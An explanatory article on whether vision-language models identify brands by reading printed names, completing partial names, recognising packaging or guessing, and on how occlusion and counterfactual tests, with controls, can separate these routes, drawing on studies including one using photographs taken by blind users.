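# Do vision-language models recognise brands or read their names?

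## Reading, recognising and guessing a brand

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT and Gemini run on models of this type, and people often use them to identify products from photographs. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of such tools and found that about three-quarters of them identified products this way at least once a week.

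Suppose a photograph shows a red drinks can turned so that only the letters "Coc" are visible, and a model correctly answers "Coca-Cola". The model may have read the three letters, or it may have recognised the red can and white script. It may also have guessed with almost no help from the photograph, since Coca-Cola is a likely answer to the question "Which cola is this?" It probably combined several of these. The combination affects which errors the model makes when the evidence is worse. A model that depends on the letters will fail when a hand covers them, and a model that depends on the colour may misname a supermarket's own cola in a red can.

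### From pixels to a name

Most current vision-language models have three parts in a row, a layout that *From Pixels to Words* (2026) traces to the open model LLaVA.

The image encoder first cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each one, a long list of numbers that describes the patch in the context of those around it. Encoders commonly learn from captioned images. Training makes the vector for a picture more similar to the vector for its own caption and less similar to those for other captions. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this kind of training for Qwen 2.5 VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Captions of product photographs often contain the brand's name, so the encoder can plausibly link the look of a can to the word "Coca-Cola" before the language model plays any part.

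Next, the visual projector converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the projector in the newer Qwen3-VL as a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one vector.

The language model receives these vectors in one sequence with the user's question. In the words of *A failure of Imagination*, they enter "like the embedding of any other token", a token being a word or a piece of one. The language model then produces the answer one token at a time. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, write the step as a formula. At position i the model computes

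p(yᵢ | V, T, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

which is the probability of each possible next token yᵢ, given the image vectors V, the tokens of the question T and the answer so far. The software picks a token, usually a probable one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step.

For the red can, the decisive step is generating "Coca". The letters, the colour, the wording of the question and the brand's frequency in the training data can all affect the probability of "Coca", and the finished answer doesn't show how much each contributed. Once the model has written "Coca", "Cola" would follow with hardly any help from the picture.

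Some newer models process images in fewer steps. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family in which most sizes have an image encoder of 150 or 550 million parameters, but the 12-billion-parameter model has none. That model uses a single matrix multiplication to convert each patch of 48 by 48 pixels into an input for the language model, which does nearly all the interpretation.

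Reading usually happens inside this same network. Liu and colleagues note that older systems for text in photographs had separate stages for finding the text, recognising it and applying a language model. In a vision-language model, the patches that contain "Coc" pass through the same encoder and projector as the patches that contain only red paint. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) identifies components inside the language model that concentrate on the patches with text, though how far reading and recognising run separately is a further question. A developer can run a text-recognition program beside the model and paste its output into the question, but the model can read without one.

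The network also learns both skills from one body of training data. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team assembled tens of millions of images with transcribed text and a large collection about named entities, including foods, vehicles, electronics and clothing. The team sampled prominent entities more heavily than obscure ones. World knowledge here means what a model has learned about brands in training and can use when the image does not spell it out. If brands are like other entities in this respect, a model should know more about Coca-Cola than about a regional juice maker.

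### The cues on a product

A brand's name is only one of the things that give it away. Malarz, Manjak and colleagues (2025), in *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING*, study how to strip brands out of AI-generated pictures. They point to the contour of the Coca-Cola bottle and the "kidney" grille of a BMW, both of which remain recognisable after the logo has gone. On an ordinary product the cues are:

- the wordmark, which is the brand's name as printed on the product or in the logo;
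- other printed text, such as "zero sugar", a slogan or the manufacturer's address;
- a brand symbol, meaning a logo, or part of one, that contains no letters (the Nike swoosh);
- colours, shape and layout, which together make up the trade dress;
- a mascot, like the bee on Honey Nut Cheerios;
- the surroundings, for instance a shelf label or a matching carton next to the can.

Reading and recognising a brand can overlap. The Coca-Cola script is a wordmark, but its curves are so familiar that they can also work as a picture, and BMW's round badge contains the company's letters. A model might therefore name a brand from its lettering without reading it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, think this happens with decorative scripts, where models returned a clean brand name for text that the researchers considered unreadable.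 However, their own annotators marked the lettering in their example, the Michael Anthony's Pizza logo, as legible, which weakens it as evidence.

### Four routes to an answer

Reading means getting the brand name from letters visible in the image. Completion means filling in a partly visible name from the remaining letters and learned knowledge. To tell them apart, a tester needs letters that do not spell the expected word. Liu and colleagues edited a photographed sign from "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL", and models still answered "MOTEL". Nothing was missing from that sign, so this is overcorrection more than completion, but both seem to rely on the same learned expectation.

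A photograph from Garg and colleagues' collection shows the same distinction for a brand. In it, a box of the chest medicine Mucinex is blurred and on its side, with half of the "M" outside the frame. Two open models, Llama 3.2 and Molmo, gave the brand as "Aucinex", while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave "Mucinex". "Aucinex" is the wrong name, but it matches the visible shapes more closely.

Recognition means naming a brand from visual features other than letters, using knowledge learned in training. Unlike completion, it works without any letters. Malarz and colleagues used an image editor to erase the badges from 99 generated images of BMW cars, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking still chose BMW for all 99. Erasing the badges also removed their letters, so the model had none to complete. However, the task was easier than an open question because the model chose from twelve brands and a "no brand"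 option, and only three of the twelve brands make cars.

In uninformed guessing, a model gives a name that nothing in the image supports, based on what is common or on the wording of the question. A tester can detect this by asking the same question about images that contain no evidence of a brand. Malarz and colleagues did this with 1,200 generated images of unbranded things. With the best of four prompts, the same Qwen model named a brand in 21% of them, and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B did so in 47%. These figures do not overturn the BMW result, but they show why a correct name must be compared with a baseline before it counts as recognition.

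A stricter control leaves out the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro about images without attaching any. On average, the models described details of the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. They invented car number plates and expiry dates, among other things.

Many real errors fall between recognition and blind guessing. In one photograph used by Garg and colleagues, the framing cut off the name on a blue twelve-pack of Sprite Zero but left the word "zero". Three models answered Pepsi and GPT-4.1 answered Dr Pepper. A blue box of zero-sugar drink is some evidence for Pepsi, but not enough to name it. Another photograph, which resembles the red can in the opening example, shows a red tin of Manwich sauce turned so that little more of the logo than its "M" is visible. Gemini named Campbell's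 and Molmo named Hunt's, while GPT-4.1 and Llama described a tomato product and gave no brand. Those last two captions are examples of abstention, which means declining to name all or part of what the user wants because the evidence is too weak.

### Why "text or world knowledge" is the wrong choice

Completing a partly visible brand name takes both the text and world knowledge, so the answer can't be attributed to just one of them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini, for example, named Tide PODS from a detergent bag in the same collection that shows "Tid" and "DS". The letters alone don't determine the name, since "Tidy" begins the same way, and knowledge of detergents without the letters leaves many candidates. The bag's orange and yellow pattern may also have helped.

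Even when a brand's name is in full view, a model needs some knowledge to pick it out from the other words on the package, especially since names like Tide, Apple, Puma and Monster are also ordinary English words. Molmo labelled a carton of O Organics almond milk as possibly "Horizon Organic", which Garg and colleagues attribute to the model reading the word "organics" and associating it with the wrong company.

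It seems more useful to ask how much the answer depends on each cue. Would it still be "Tide" if the letters were removed from the bag, or if the image showed only "Tid" and "DS" in plain type on a white card? Covering part of the image can test the first case, although the answer can change for more than one reason.

### Three questions about one can

"Which brand is this?" accepts any route. For the can at an angle the correct answer is Coca-Cola, however the model arrived at it.

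A model asked "What words are visible?" should report only what it can read, which on this can is "Coc". If it replies "Coca-Cola", it has named the brand correctly but transcribed the can wrongly. This error is text hallucination, which means reporting words as visible when the image does not contain them. Li and colleagues tested for it by sorting logos into pure text, pure symbol and hybrid. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, transcribed 99.8% of the pure-text logos exactly, but it refrained from producing text for only 47% of the pure symbols. The scoring is strict because it treats any brand name as a claim about visible text, and a user who wanted the brand would have welcomed many of those answers. But the researchers also told models to extract only text they could visually read, and the models still gave brand names.

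Confusing these two questions does little harm with a soft drink, but it matters more with documents. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) considers partly covered identity cards and faded prescriptions, where models also fill in text that is likely from the language alone. General knowledge can't reveal a missing digit in an ID number, so a model that fills one in is guessing, even though its output looks like a transcription.

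Asking a model "How do you know?" prompts it to explain how it identified a brand. It might reply that it can see the white Coca-Cola lettering. The model generates this explanation token by token, just as it generated the name, and the explanation may not describe how it arrived at the name. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations by editing the feature that the model had cited and asking again. In one case, a model identified a racket and cited its strings. When the researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model still answered "racket" and cited strings.

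Six models gave an answer and an explanation that both fitted the edited picture in 44% to 60% of tests, with Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring highest. The tests covered everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations, so the figures do not apply directly to brands. An unchanged answer is not in itself a failure under this scheme. If someone erased the lettering on the can, "Coca-Cola" could still be a sound answer based on the colour and design, but the model would be at fault if its explanation still cited the lettering.

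The timing of the explanation may matter too. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) compares the reasoning that eight open models wrote before answering with the explanations they gave afterwards. When removing an object strongly shifted a model's answer, the later explanations mentioned that object more consistently. A user who asks "How do you know?" after hearing the brand may therefore get a somewhat better account than the earlier reasoning would give, but it still needs checking against the picture.

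## What covering part of an image can prove

Since a model's explanation of how it identified a brand may be wrong, researchers often change the picture and compare the answers. The basic tool is a counterfactual pair, two images that should differ only in the feature under test. For the red can, the pair might be a photograph and the same photograph without the lettering. If the model answers "Coca-Cola" to the first and "a red drinks can" to the second, it seems to have relied on the letters.

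That conclusion may well be right, but it depends on several assumptions about the edit and about how the model reacts to it.

### What each edit removes

Occlusion means covering or removing part of an image, for instance with an opaque box, blur, or inpainting, where software fills the gap with plausible background. Reframing means changing which part of the scene the picture shows, by cropping it or taking a second photograph. In a conflict test, the tester changes one cue so that it points to a different answer from the others.

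| Edit | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box | The letters, plus the colours and lettering style beneath the box | An obvious sign that something is missing, and perhaps a clue to the length of the name |
| Blur | The fine strokes of the letters | Colours, word length and often the rough shape of the word |
| Inpainting | The letters and their style | A package that seems never to have had a name, or stray shapes from the software |
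| Crop | Everything outside the new frame | The rest of the package, which now fills more of the picture |
| Second photograph | Whatever the new angle hides | An unedited picture, with different light, focus and perspective |
| Conflicting cue | The original name, symbol or colour | Evidence for a wrong answer |

Blurring is a poor way to remove text because a model may still complete the name from what is left. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) suggests that the knowledge of language that makes these models strong readers may also lead them to silently rewrite imperfect text. A correct answer to a blurred "Coca-Cola" could therefore come from the remaining traces of the letters, so it doesn't prove that the model recognised the brand.

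An opaque box removes the letters more reliably, but few ordinary photographs contain one. *What Do They See?* (2026), a study of driving models, prefers photorealistic inpainting to flat colour, blur or pasted objects because it keeps the edited picture closer to the kind of image the model was trained on.

The choice of edit can considerably change a model's description of an image. *See or Guess* (2024) made two edited versions of a photograph of a girl carrying two large black shopping bags. The older captioning model BLIP-2 described a person sitting on the floor with a black bag when part of the photograph was masked, and a metal gear next to a credit card when inpainting was used instead.

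Photographing a product such as a cereal box twice, once with the name in the frame and once without it, avoids editing traces. This is also closer to how people point a phone at a shelf, but the two pictures will differ in more than the name.

Replacing a cue and removing it test different things. If a model answers "Pepsi" when shown a Coca-Cola can with "Pepsi" printed on it, it has evidently used the word. It might still have recognised the can with no word on it, which can be tested by removing the word.

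### The inference, premise by premise

Suppose a model names most packages correctly, and does much worse after a tester covers the wordmarks. The usual argument is:

1. The edit removed the text and no other evidence of the brand.
2. The model treats the edited image as it would treat an ordinary photograph.
3. The fall in correct naming reflects lost evidence and not a greater tendency to refuse.
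4. So the model relied on the text.

### Did the edit remove only the text?

Covering the Coca-Cola script hides both the letters and their familiar curves, so it can't show which of the two mattered. To separate them, a tester could reprint the name in plain type, which keeps the letters but removes the script.

Editing software can also make changes the tester didn't want. *CrimEdit* (2025) notes that basic inpainting models often put unwanted objects into the gap. On a package, such an object could look like another logo. Changes can also spread beyond the gap. In an experiment in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026), software that removed a television also removed its pink light from the surrounding wall.

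People can catch some of these faults by comparing the two versions. For *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), annotators inspected 100 edited frames from three removal methods. They rated separately whether the object was gone, whether its visual effects were gone, and whether the rest of the frame was intact.

Automatic filters take less work. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* describes a pipeline that rejected a pair if more than 20% of the pixels had changed, or if less than half of the changed area lay on the target object. Only 36% of the candidates from one dataset and 41% from the other passed all the filters. In a manual check of 141 examples, the edit and its description were correct in 88%. Rejecting so many candidates improves the remaining pairs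 but also changes the sample. A brand test filtered this way would probably lose many packages on which the name fills most of the front, and text may matter most on those packages.

Even a clean edit changes part of the image, and that alone might lower the score. The standard control is an edit of the same size elsewhere in the image. Steinberg and Gal (2026) used this control in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, a study of how text information moves through five open models. They edited everyday photographs that contained signs, labels and screens. They enlarged the boxes marking the text by 10% so that no letter edges remained, filled them by inpainting and checked 50 of the results by eye.

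The researchers then compared each model's internal activity on the two versions of a picture and found the main directions in which it differed. If those directions carry the text, suppressing them should stop the model from reading. In a comparison of two inpainting programs and simple blur, suppression lowered reading accuracy by 64 to 70 percentage points. As a control, Steinberg and Gal edited areas without text, matching the number, size and proportions of the boxes in each image. Suppressing the directions found from these edits lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

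This is strong evidence that the pairs isolated the effect of text rather than editing damage. The three removal methods also gave similar results here, although blur is riskier for testing whether a model can still name a brand. Steinberg and Gal warn that inpainting is less dependable on dense documents, where the text is closely tied to the layout. The back of a medicine box probably poses the same problem.

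In a brand test, the tester also has to keep the control cover off the mascot, because covering the mascot removes evidence of the brand too.

### Does the model treat the result as an ordinary photograph?

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed that covering parts of an image can itself badly distort a model's answers. They blacked out small square patches of photographs and tested ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier. As they covered more patches, its answers drifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The classifier seemed to be responding to the pattern of black squares. Its answers also changed quickly when the researchers covered the least relevant patches first, so an observer could easily have mistaken those patches for important ones.

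They called this missingness bias. It was much smaller in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, when they left the unwanted patches out of the input instead of painting them black. The transformer often kept its original answer even with large parts of the picture missing. But a tester needs access to the model's internals to leave patches out, which rules this method out for most commercial systems.

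These were classifiers with a fixed list of answers, and scattered black squares disrupt an image more than one box over a name. Jain and colleagues also found that ResNet-50 performed much better on images with missing patches after training on such images. The training data for current vision-language models probably includes plenty of redacted documents and objects partly covered by stickers or fingers, so a single box may affect these models less. This is reason for some optimism about the premise, but a tester still has to check it.

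One check is to inpaint areas that don't contain the text. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, tested this with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Web images containing text scored 0.336 on average with their own captions. The average fell to 0.297 when the researchers inpainted all the detected text, but only to 0.326 when they instead inpainted areas shaped like the text in other images.

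Inpainting randomly placed areas therefore produced about a quarter of the fall, which leaves roughly three-quarters for the text itself. The text's true share may be higher, since some of those areas could have overlapped real words. The same subtraction works for any model, including current visual assistants, which are much more complex than CLIP.

Another check is to run the editing software without removing anything. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* reports this control for Qwen3.5-9B on 500 images. The model's preferred answer changed in 9.4% of cases when the editor removed an object, and in 3.6% when it was instructed to preserve the picture. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%.

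Removing the object thus added 5.8 percentage points in both conditions. But in the reasoning condition, about 8% of answers changed even when nothing was missing from the picture, so reporting the full 13.8% as the effect of the object would more than double that effect.

One control is to run the editor without removing anything, which shows the effect of traces it leaves anywhere in the image. The other is to cover an equal-sized area elsewhere, which shows the effect of losing that much of the picture.

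### Did the model lose the evidence, or refuse?

When the name is covered, the model may reply that it can't identify the brand. A right-or-wrong score treats this reply the same as naming the wrong company. The reply may be a sensible response to weak evidence, or the model may have become more cautious for another reason, such as taking a black box over the name for a deliberate redaction.

A model's refusal rate can change even when it loses no evidence. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026), adding a blank image to harmless written requests raised Gemma-3-12B's refusal rate from 4.5% to 15.6% and Qwen3-VL-2B's from 40% to 74%. These models were refusing on safety grounds, so the results do not show that covering a logo has a similar effect.

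How much this matters to a result is clear from Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*. They gave models questions from Japanese healthcare licensing exams, once with the accompanying images and once without. GPT-5 mini refused 20% of the questions when the images were missing. The estimated benefit of the images then depended on how the researchers treated those refusals:

| Treatment of refusals | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
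|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 23.1 points | 22.9 points |
| Leave those questions out | 12.2 points | 17.0 points |
| Substitute the accuracy of forced guesses | 18.1 points | 20.1 points |

For the last row, the researchers repeated the refused questions and told both models to guess. Each got about 25% right, only slightly better than the roughly 20% expected by chance, so the models had been right to refuse.

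A brand test could use the same procedure. The tester would count correct names, wrong names and refusals separately, then ask for a best guess wherever the model refused. If the guesses were often correct, the covered picture still contained enough evidence to identify the brand, and the edit had mainly made the model less willing to answer.

Counting refusals separately is particularly important when comparing models. When *OneScene-Bench* (2026) tested models with the images missing, Qwen3-VL-32B never refused to answer, while Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial reasoning but only 21 of 700 about counting.

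A model's refusal to answer is also an unreliable sign that the evidence is gone. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) examines spatial questions that became unanswerable because something blocked the view. No model exceeded 55% on both the share of its refusals that were justified and the share of unanswerable questions it refused.

### Why one answer per picture is not enough

A model can give different answers to the same picture because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Small, irrelevant changes to the input can also change the answer. If a model names a brand before the edit and misses it afterwards, the edit may not have caused the miss.

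Xun and colleagues sorted questions by whether a model answered them correctly both with and without the image, only with it, only without it, or neither time. For the models built for medicine, 16% to 20% of the questions were answered correctly only with the image or only without it, in similar numbers. Either the images helped and misled these models about equally, or the models did not use the images and their answers were unstable.

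To find out, the researchers used 185 questions whose answer options were pictures. The medical models averaged 19.8% on these, while chance was 20.4%, so instability is the better explanation. In a brand test, then, a few changed answers prove little, and the tester should report how many products the model gained as well as how many it lost.

Repeated sampling directly addresses random variation in a model's answers. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein use it in Counterfactual Semantic Saliency (CSS), a method that measures how much a description of a scene changes when one object is removed. GPT-4o lists the objects in a photograph, a second program outlines them, and Google's image model Nano Banana 2 removes them one at a time. The model under test then describes the original and each edited version five times.

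Another program converts every description into a vector. For an object o, the score is

CSS(o) = 1 − (1/N²) Σⱼ Σₖ cos(E(dⱼ), E(d′ₖ))

where dⱼ is a description of the original, d′ₖ is a description of the edited version, E converts a description into its vector, and N is 5. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The formula averages it over all 25 pairs of descriptions, so a higher score means that removing the object changed the descriptions more.

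Wen and colleagues applied this to 307 scenes and 1,306 edited versions. Annotators first checked that the objects were gone from the edited versions. The study tested 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and collected descriptions from 227 people, none of whom saw two versions of the same scene. The models agreed with people on the most important object in 57% to 65% of scenes, while two groups of people agreed with each other in 73%. An object's size affected the models' descriptions more than people's.

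The researchers then tested whether their editing software could have produced these results. They recreated every edited scene with an older inpainting program of a different type, and the gap between models and people remained. They also measured stray changes outside the removed object. These correlated only weakly with the object's size (−0.17), and nearly all the models responded to them much as people did, so they are unlikely to explain the models' sensitivity to size.

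A brand test could keep this design but replace the cosine with a simpler measure, the share of the five answers that name the brand. The cosine is less suitable here because two batches of descriptions of the same unedited picture would usually differ a little, giving a score above zero even when nothing has changed. This matters less when ranking objects within one scene, because every comparison uses the same descriptions of the original.

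CSS also shows why an unchanged answer is hard to interpret. In one scene, removing a fishing rod changed people's descriptions from fishing equipment to "a bunch of trash". Models could often infer the missing context from the remaining objects, and they sometimes described the removed object as if it were still there. A model that still answers "Coca-Cola" after the letters are removed may have used the other cues or guessed a likely name without much evidence.

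### A worked example with two cues

Testing the text and the visual cues (the symbol, colours, shape and so on) separately and together helps to show whether a model recognises a brand or reads its name. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. A tester has photographs of 200 products and makes four versions of each: one with both the text and the visual cues, one with only the text, one with only the visual cues, and one with neither.

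| | Visual cues present | Visual cues removed |
|---|---|---|
| Text present | 96% correct (192 products) | 88% correct (176) |
| Text covered | 62% correct (124) | 8% correct (16) |

Covering the text in the full picture lowers the score by 34 points, from 96 to 62. Removing the visual cues instead lowers it by only 8 points, to 88, but this smaller drop doesn't prove that the visual cues hardly matter.

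The bottom row shows that each cue adds far more accuracy when the other is missing. With neither cue, the model is right 8% of the time, presumably by guessing common brands. Adding only the visual cues raises this to 62%, a gain of 54 points, and adding only the text raises it to 88%, a gain of 80 points.

The interaction measures this difference:

96 − 88 − 62 + 8 = −46 points

The two cues partly substitute for each other, since either one is enough for many products. With both cues the model scores 96%, which is 46 points below the 142% it would score if their gains added up (8 + 80 + 54). The drop in score from removing just one cue therefore understates how useful that cue is.

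A large negative interaction can appear even if reading and recognition don't interfere with each other inside the model. Suppose they worked independently, and the model failed only when both failed. Text alone fails for 12% of products and visual cues alone for 38%, so both would fail for 0.12 × 0.38, or about 5%. The model would then be correct for about 95% of products, close to the 96% in the table.

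Suppose a control cover of equal size elsewhere on the package leaves 92% correct. Covering an area of that size then lowers accuracy by 4 points on its own, so the text-specific loss is 34 − 4 = 30 points. This assumes that the control cover hid nothing that identifies the brand. If it sometimes hid the mascot, 4 points is too large a deduction and 30 is too low.

The 34-point drop is also a net figure. It equals 68 products, but the model might have missed 74 that it identified with the text visible and identified 6 that it had missed before. Asking about each version several times would show how many of those changes were stable. If many of the 76 failures with the text covered were refusals, the tester would want to make the model guess before attributing them to missing evidence.

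### Needed and sufficient

The word "relied" in the argument's conclusion can mean that the model needed a cue or that the cue was sufficient. A cue is needed if the model fails when only that cue is removed, and sufficient if the model succeeds with that cue alone. In the invented example, text is needed for roughly a third of the products and sufficient for nearly nine in ten, counting the few lucky guesses. The visual cues are needed for about 8% and sufficient for 62%.

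Part of a product's packaging can be sufficient for recognising the brand, needed for it, or both. On a Coca-Cola can, the letters and the design may each be sufficient, in which case neither is needed. On a carton from a regional juice maker, the name may be both needed and sufficient. The "Tid" and "DS" on the detergent bag might be needed but not sufficient if the model also used the orange and yellow pattern.

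Covering the text tests whether a model needs it to identify the brand. Testing whether the text is enough by itself requires showing it without the product. Lin and colleagues made such images for CLIP by printing words on blank backgrounds in four combinations of black, white and grey. The equivalent here would be a brand name on a white card, though a model may be less likely to treat a word on a card as a brand.

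A correct answer after the text is removed can show that the remaining cues were sufficient, provided that the model does much better than it would by guessing. It does not show that the model used those cues when the text was visible. In Malarz and colleagues' test with erased BMW badges, the model could choose BMW from the list without seeing the badges, but on an ordinary photograph the badge might still have determined the answer.

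*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) describes a related effect in image classifiers. When researchers remove the strongest features and retrain the classifier, it can come to rely mainly on the weaker features that remain. A vision-language model isn't retrained between two photographs of a can, but it may already have learned several ways to identify the brand and use another when the letters are hidden.

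If correct naming falls when the text is covered, and controls have ruled out damage, refusals and chance, a tester can conclude more firmly that the model needed the text, given the other cues in those photographs. The model may need the text on a can in a dim photograph that hides the colours, but recognise the same can without any letters in daylight. When the text and the other cues are each enough on their own, removing them one at a time cannot show which the model used. To find that out, a tester has to make the cues disagree or examine the model's internal activity.

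## Partly visible packaging in photographs taken by blind people

A blind person photographing a product can't easily check whether its name is in the frame, so many such pictures cut off part of the name. Garg and colleagues used such photographs to test two commercial vision-language models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two open ones from 2024, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B.

These pictures are unedited, so they contain no black boxes or traces of inpainting. However, because nobody controlled what each picture left out, it is harder to attribute a wrong answer to missing text.

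### How the test worked

The photographs come from VizWiz, a public research collection of pictures taken by blind people. Garg and colleagues started with 23,431 of them and kept the 14,398 that at least three of five crowdworkers had managed to caption and in which crowdworkers had noted some text. They treated the text as a rough sign that the picture showed a product.

They then formed a clean group of photographs in which four or five crowdworkers had found nothing wrong, and a flawed group in which four or five had reported the same problem, such as blur, rotation or bad framing. Four researchers went through both groups by hand and removed books, clothing, pictures of several products and anything they couldn't identify with confidence. The final set has 1,859 photographs, 729 clean and 1,130 flawed.

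For each photograph, one researcher recorded the product, brand and variety, sometimes after looking for the package online, and a second researcher checked the entry. Sighted people had therefore identified every product in the set, including those the models missed, although the researchers could search online and the models saw only the picture.

Each model wrote one caption per photograph, 7,436 in all. The researchers graded the captions by hand without knowing which model had written each one or what was wrong with the picture. On a trial batch of 200 captions, the graders' agreement was 0.859 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

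The graders counted a caption as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right. This standard suits a shopper with an allergy, but it makes the scores a poor measure of brand naming. Molmo, for instance, gave the brand and flavour of a box of Quaker instant oatmeal, but the graders marked the caption wrong because it called the contents "oatmeal packets".

### What bad framing cost

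The scores below are rounded. The number of photographs is in brackets.

| Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (729) | 98% | 96% | 86% | 87% |
| Bad framing only (250) | 84% | 76% | 56% | about 50% |
| Blur only (143) | 78% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Rotation only (55) | 89% | 87% | 71% | 36% |
| More than one flaw (670) | 69% | 66% | 36% | 28% |

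GPT scored about 14 points lower on misframed photographs than on clean ones, and Molmo about 37 points lower. Molmo's drop is a little surprising because Garg and colleagues expected its training on overlapping image crops to make it more resistant to bad framing.

These losses can't be attributed to missing text, because a frame that cuts off the edge of a package removes colours, pictures and shape along with letters, and the misframed photographs mostly show different products from the clean ones. The study also provides very little evidence about hands covering logos, because at least two crowdworkers reported an obstruction in only 24 of the flawed photographs, too few for the researchers to analyse separately.

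To compare the flaws more formally, the researchers used logistic regression, which works with odds instead of percentages. The odds are the number of correct captions for each wrong one, so a model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. The regression has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability of a correct caption, and each x is 1 if the photograph has a certain property and 0 if it does not. Raising e to the power of a coefficient β gives the number by which that property multiplies the odds.

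In separate regressions for each model, bad framing cut GPT's odds of a correct answer by 92% and Llama's by 80%, even though GPT lost far fewer percentage points of accuracy. GPT's odds fell from about 61:1 to about 5:1, while Llama's fell from about 6:1 to 1.2:1. A nearly perfect model starts with very high odds, so even a modest number of new errors lowers them sharply. The percentages in the table are probably the better guide for choosing a model.

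### One cereal, two photographs

The most suggestive evidence about text comes from two photographs of Honey Nut Cheerios, whose captions Garg and colleagues print in an appendix. Both photographs show the cereal's bee mascot, but the second shows less of the text.

All four models named Honey Nut Cheerios from the first photograph and mentioned the bee. Molmo wrongly gave the brand as Kellogg's, but General Mills makes the cereal. The graders still accepted Molmo's caption, apparently because they had recorded the brand as "Cheerios" and the caption contained that word.

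GPT and Gemini named the cereal again from the second photograph. Both described the bee and its honey dipper, and both quoted the slogan "America's Favorite Cereal". GPT gave the net weight as 1 pound 5 ounces and Gemini gave it as 1 pound 1 ounce, so at least one of them got the small print wrong in a caption that the graders marked correct.

Llama described the second photograph as a plastic container of Heinz baked beans. Molmo answered Kellogg's Froot Loops, quoted the same slogan and described an "animated bee character holding a Froot Loop".

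Molmo evidently detected the bee mascot but did not connect it with Cheerios, perhaps partly because it wrote "Froot Loops" before it wrote anything about a bee. The wrong name was then part of the input for the rest of the caption, which might be why Molmo described the bee as holding a Froot Loop. A prompt that asked for a description of the package first and the brand last could test this.

The researchers asked Llama for the type of object, the type of product and the brand, and gave examples of each. These included "plastic container", "prepared or frozen meal" and "Heinz", which was the first brand listed. Llama answered that the object was a plastic container, the product a prepared meal and the brand Heinz. It seems to have found little it could use in the picture and taken its answer from the prompt. If so, the answer was an uninformed guess and isn't evidence of whether Llama relies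 more on a bee or a name.

The visible part of the box was enough for GPT and Gemini to name the brand, but it included a slogan. They may have recognised the box from the bee and the colours, but they could also have used the slogan, since a model that has learned which cereal is marketed as America's favourite can name the brand without using the bee.

### Could the difference be chance?

The two photographs were taken separately, so they can also differ in angle, focus and which part of the artwork is visible. Llama's caption names the wrong type of object, which is a hint that the model had trouble with the whole picture.

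Random variation is another possibility. Garg and colleagues collected the captions at a temperature of 1.0, a setting at which the software often picks tokens other than the most probable one. Suppose a model would name the cereal in 70% of its captions for either photograph, so that the missing text made no difference. With one caption for each, it would still be right on the first and wrong on the second 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time.

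Two models that behaved this way independently would both show the pattern about 4% of the time. That is low, but the researchers chose this pair as an illustration from a large collection, which is more likely to contain a striking coincidence than a small one. They had also tried temperatures from 0 to 1 and seen little effect on how well the models identified products, so sampling probably didn't distort the overall scores, though it may still have affected the answers for one box of cereal.

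Captioning the same photographs several times would show whether the result was due to chance. A third photograph, showing the bee but not the slogan, would help to show what GPT and Gemini had used.

### What the models did with part of a name

Another pair of photographs in the appendix supports a firmer conclusion. The first is the one of the Mucinex box with half of the "M" cut off, for which Llama and Molmo gave the brand as "Aucinex". In the second, the whole "M" is visible, though still blurred and sideways, and both models wrote "Mucinex".

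The box has the same white, blue and red design in both pictures, and both models described those colours in their captions for the first. If either had recognised Mucinex from its design, it should have been able to correct one damaged letter. The simplest explanation is that Llama and Molmo got the name by reading the letters, without matching it to a known medicine. The pair has the same weaknesses as the Cheerios photographs, with one caption each and slightly different framing. However, the wrong answer is still informative, because "Aucinex" is not a common brand that a model would guess and it differs from the real name only where the letter was cut.

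GPT and Gemini wrote "Mucinex" both times, so they seem to have completed the name. The graders still marked their first captions wrong because both left out "maximum strength". A model can often complete a brand name from the part that is visible, but it can't infer the strength of the tablets from the brand.

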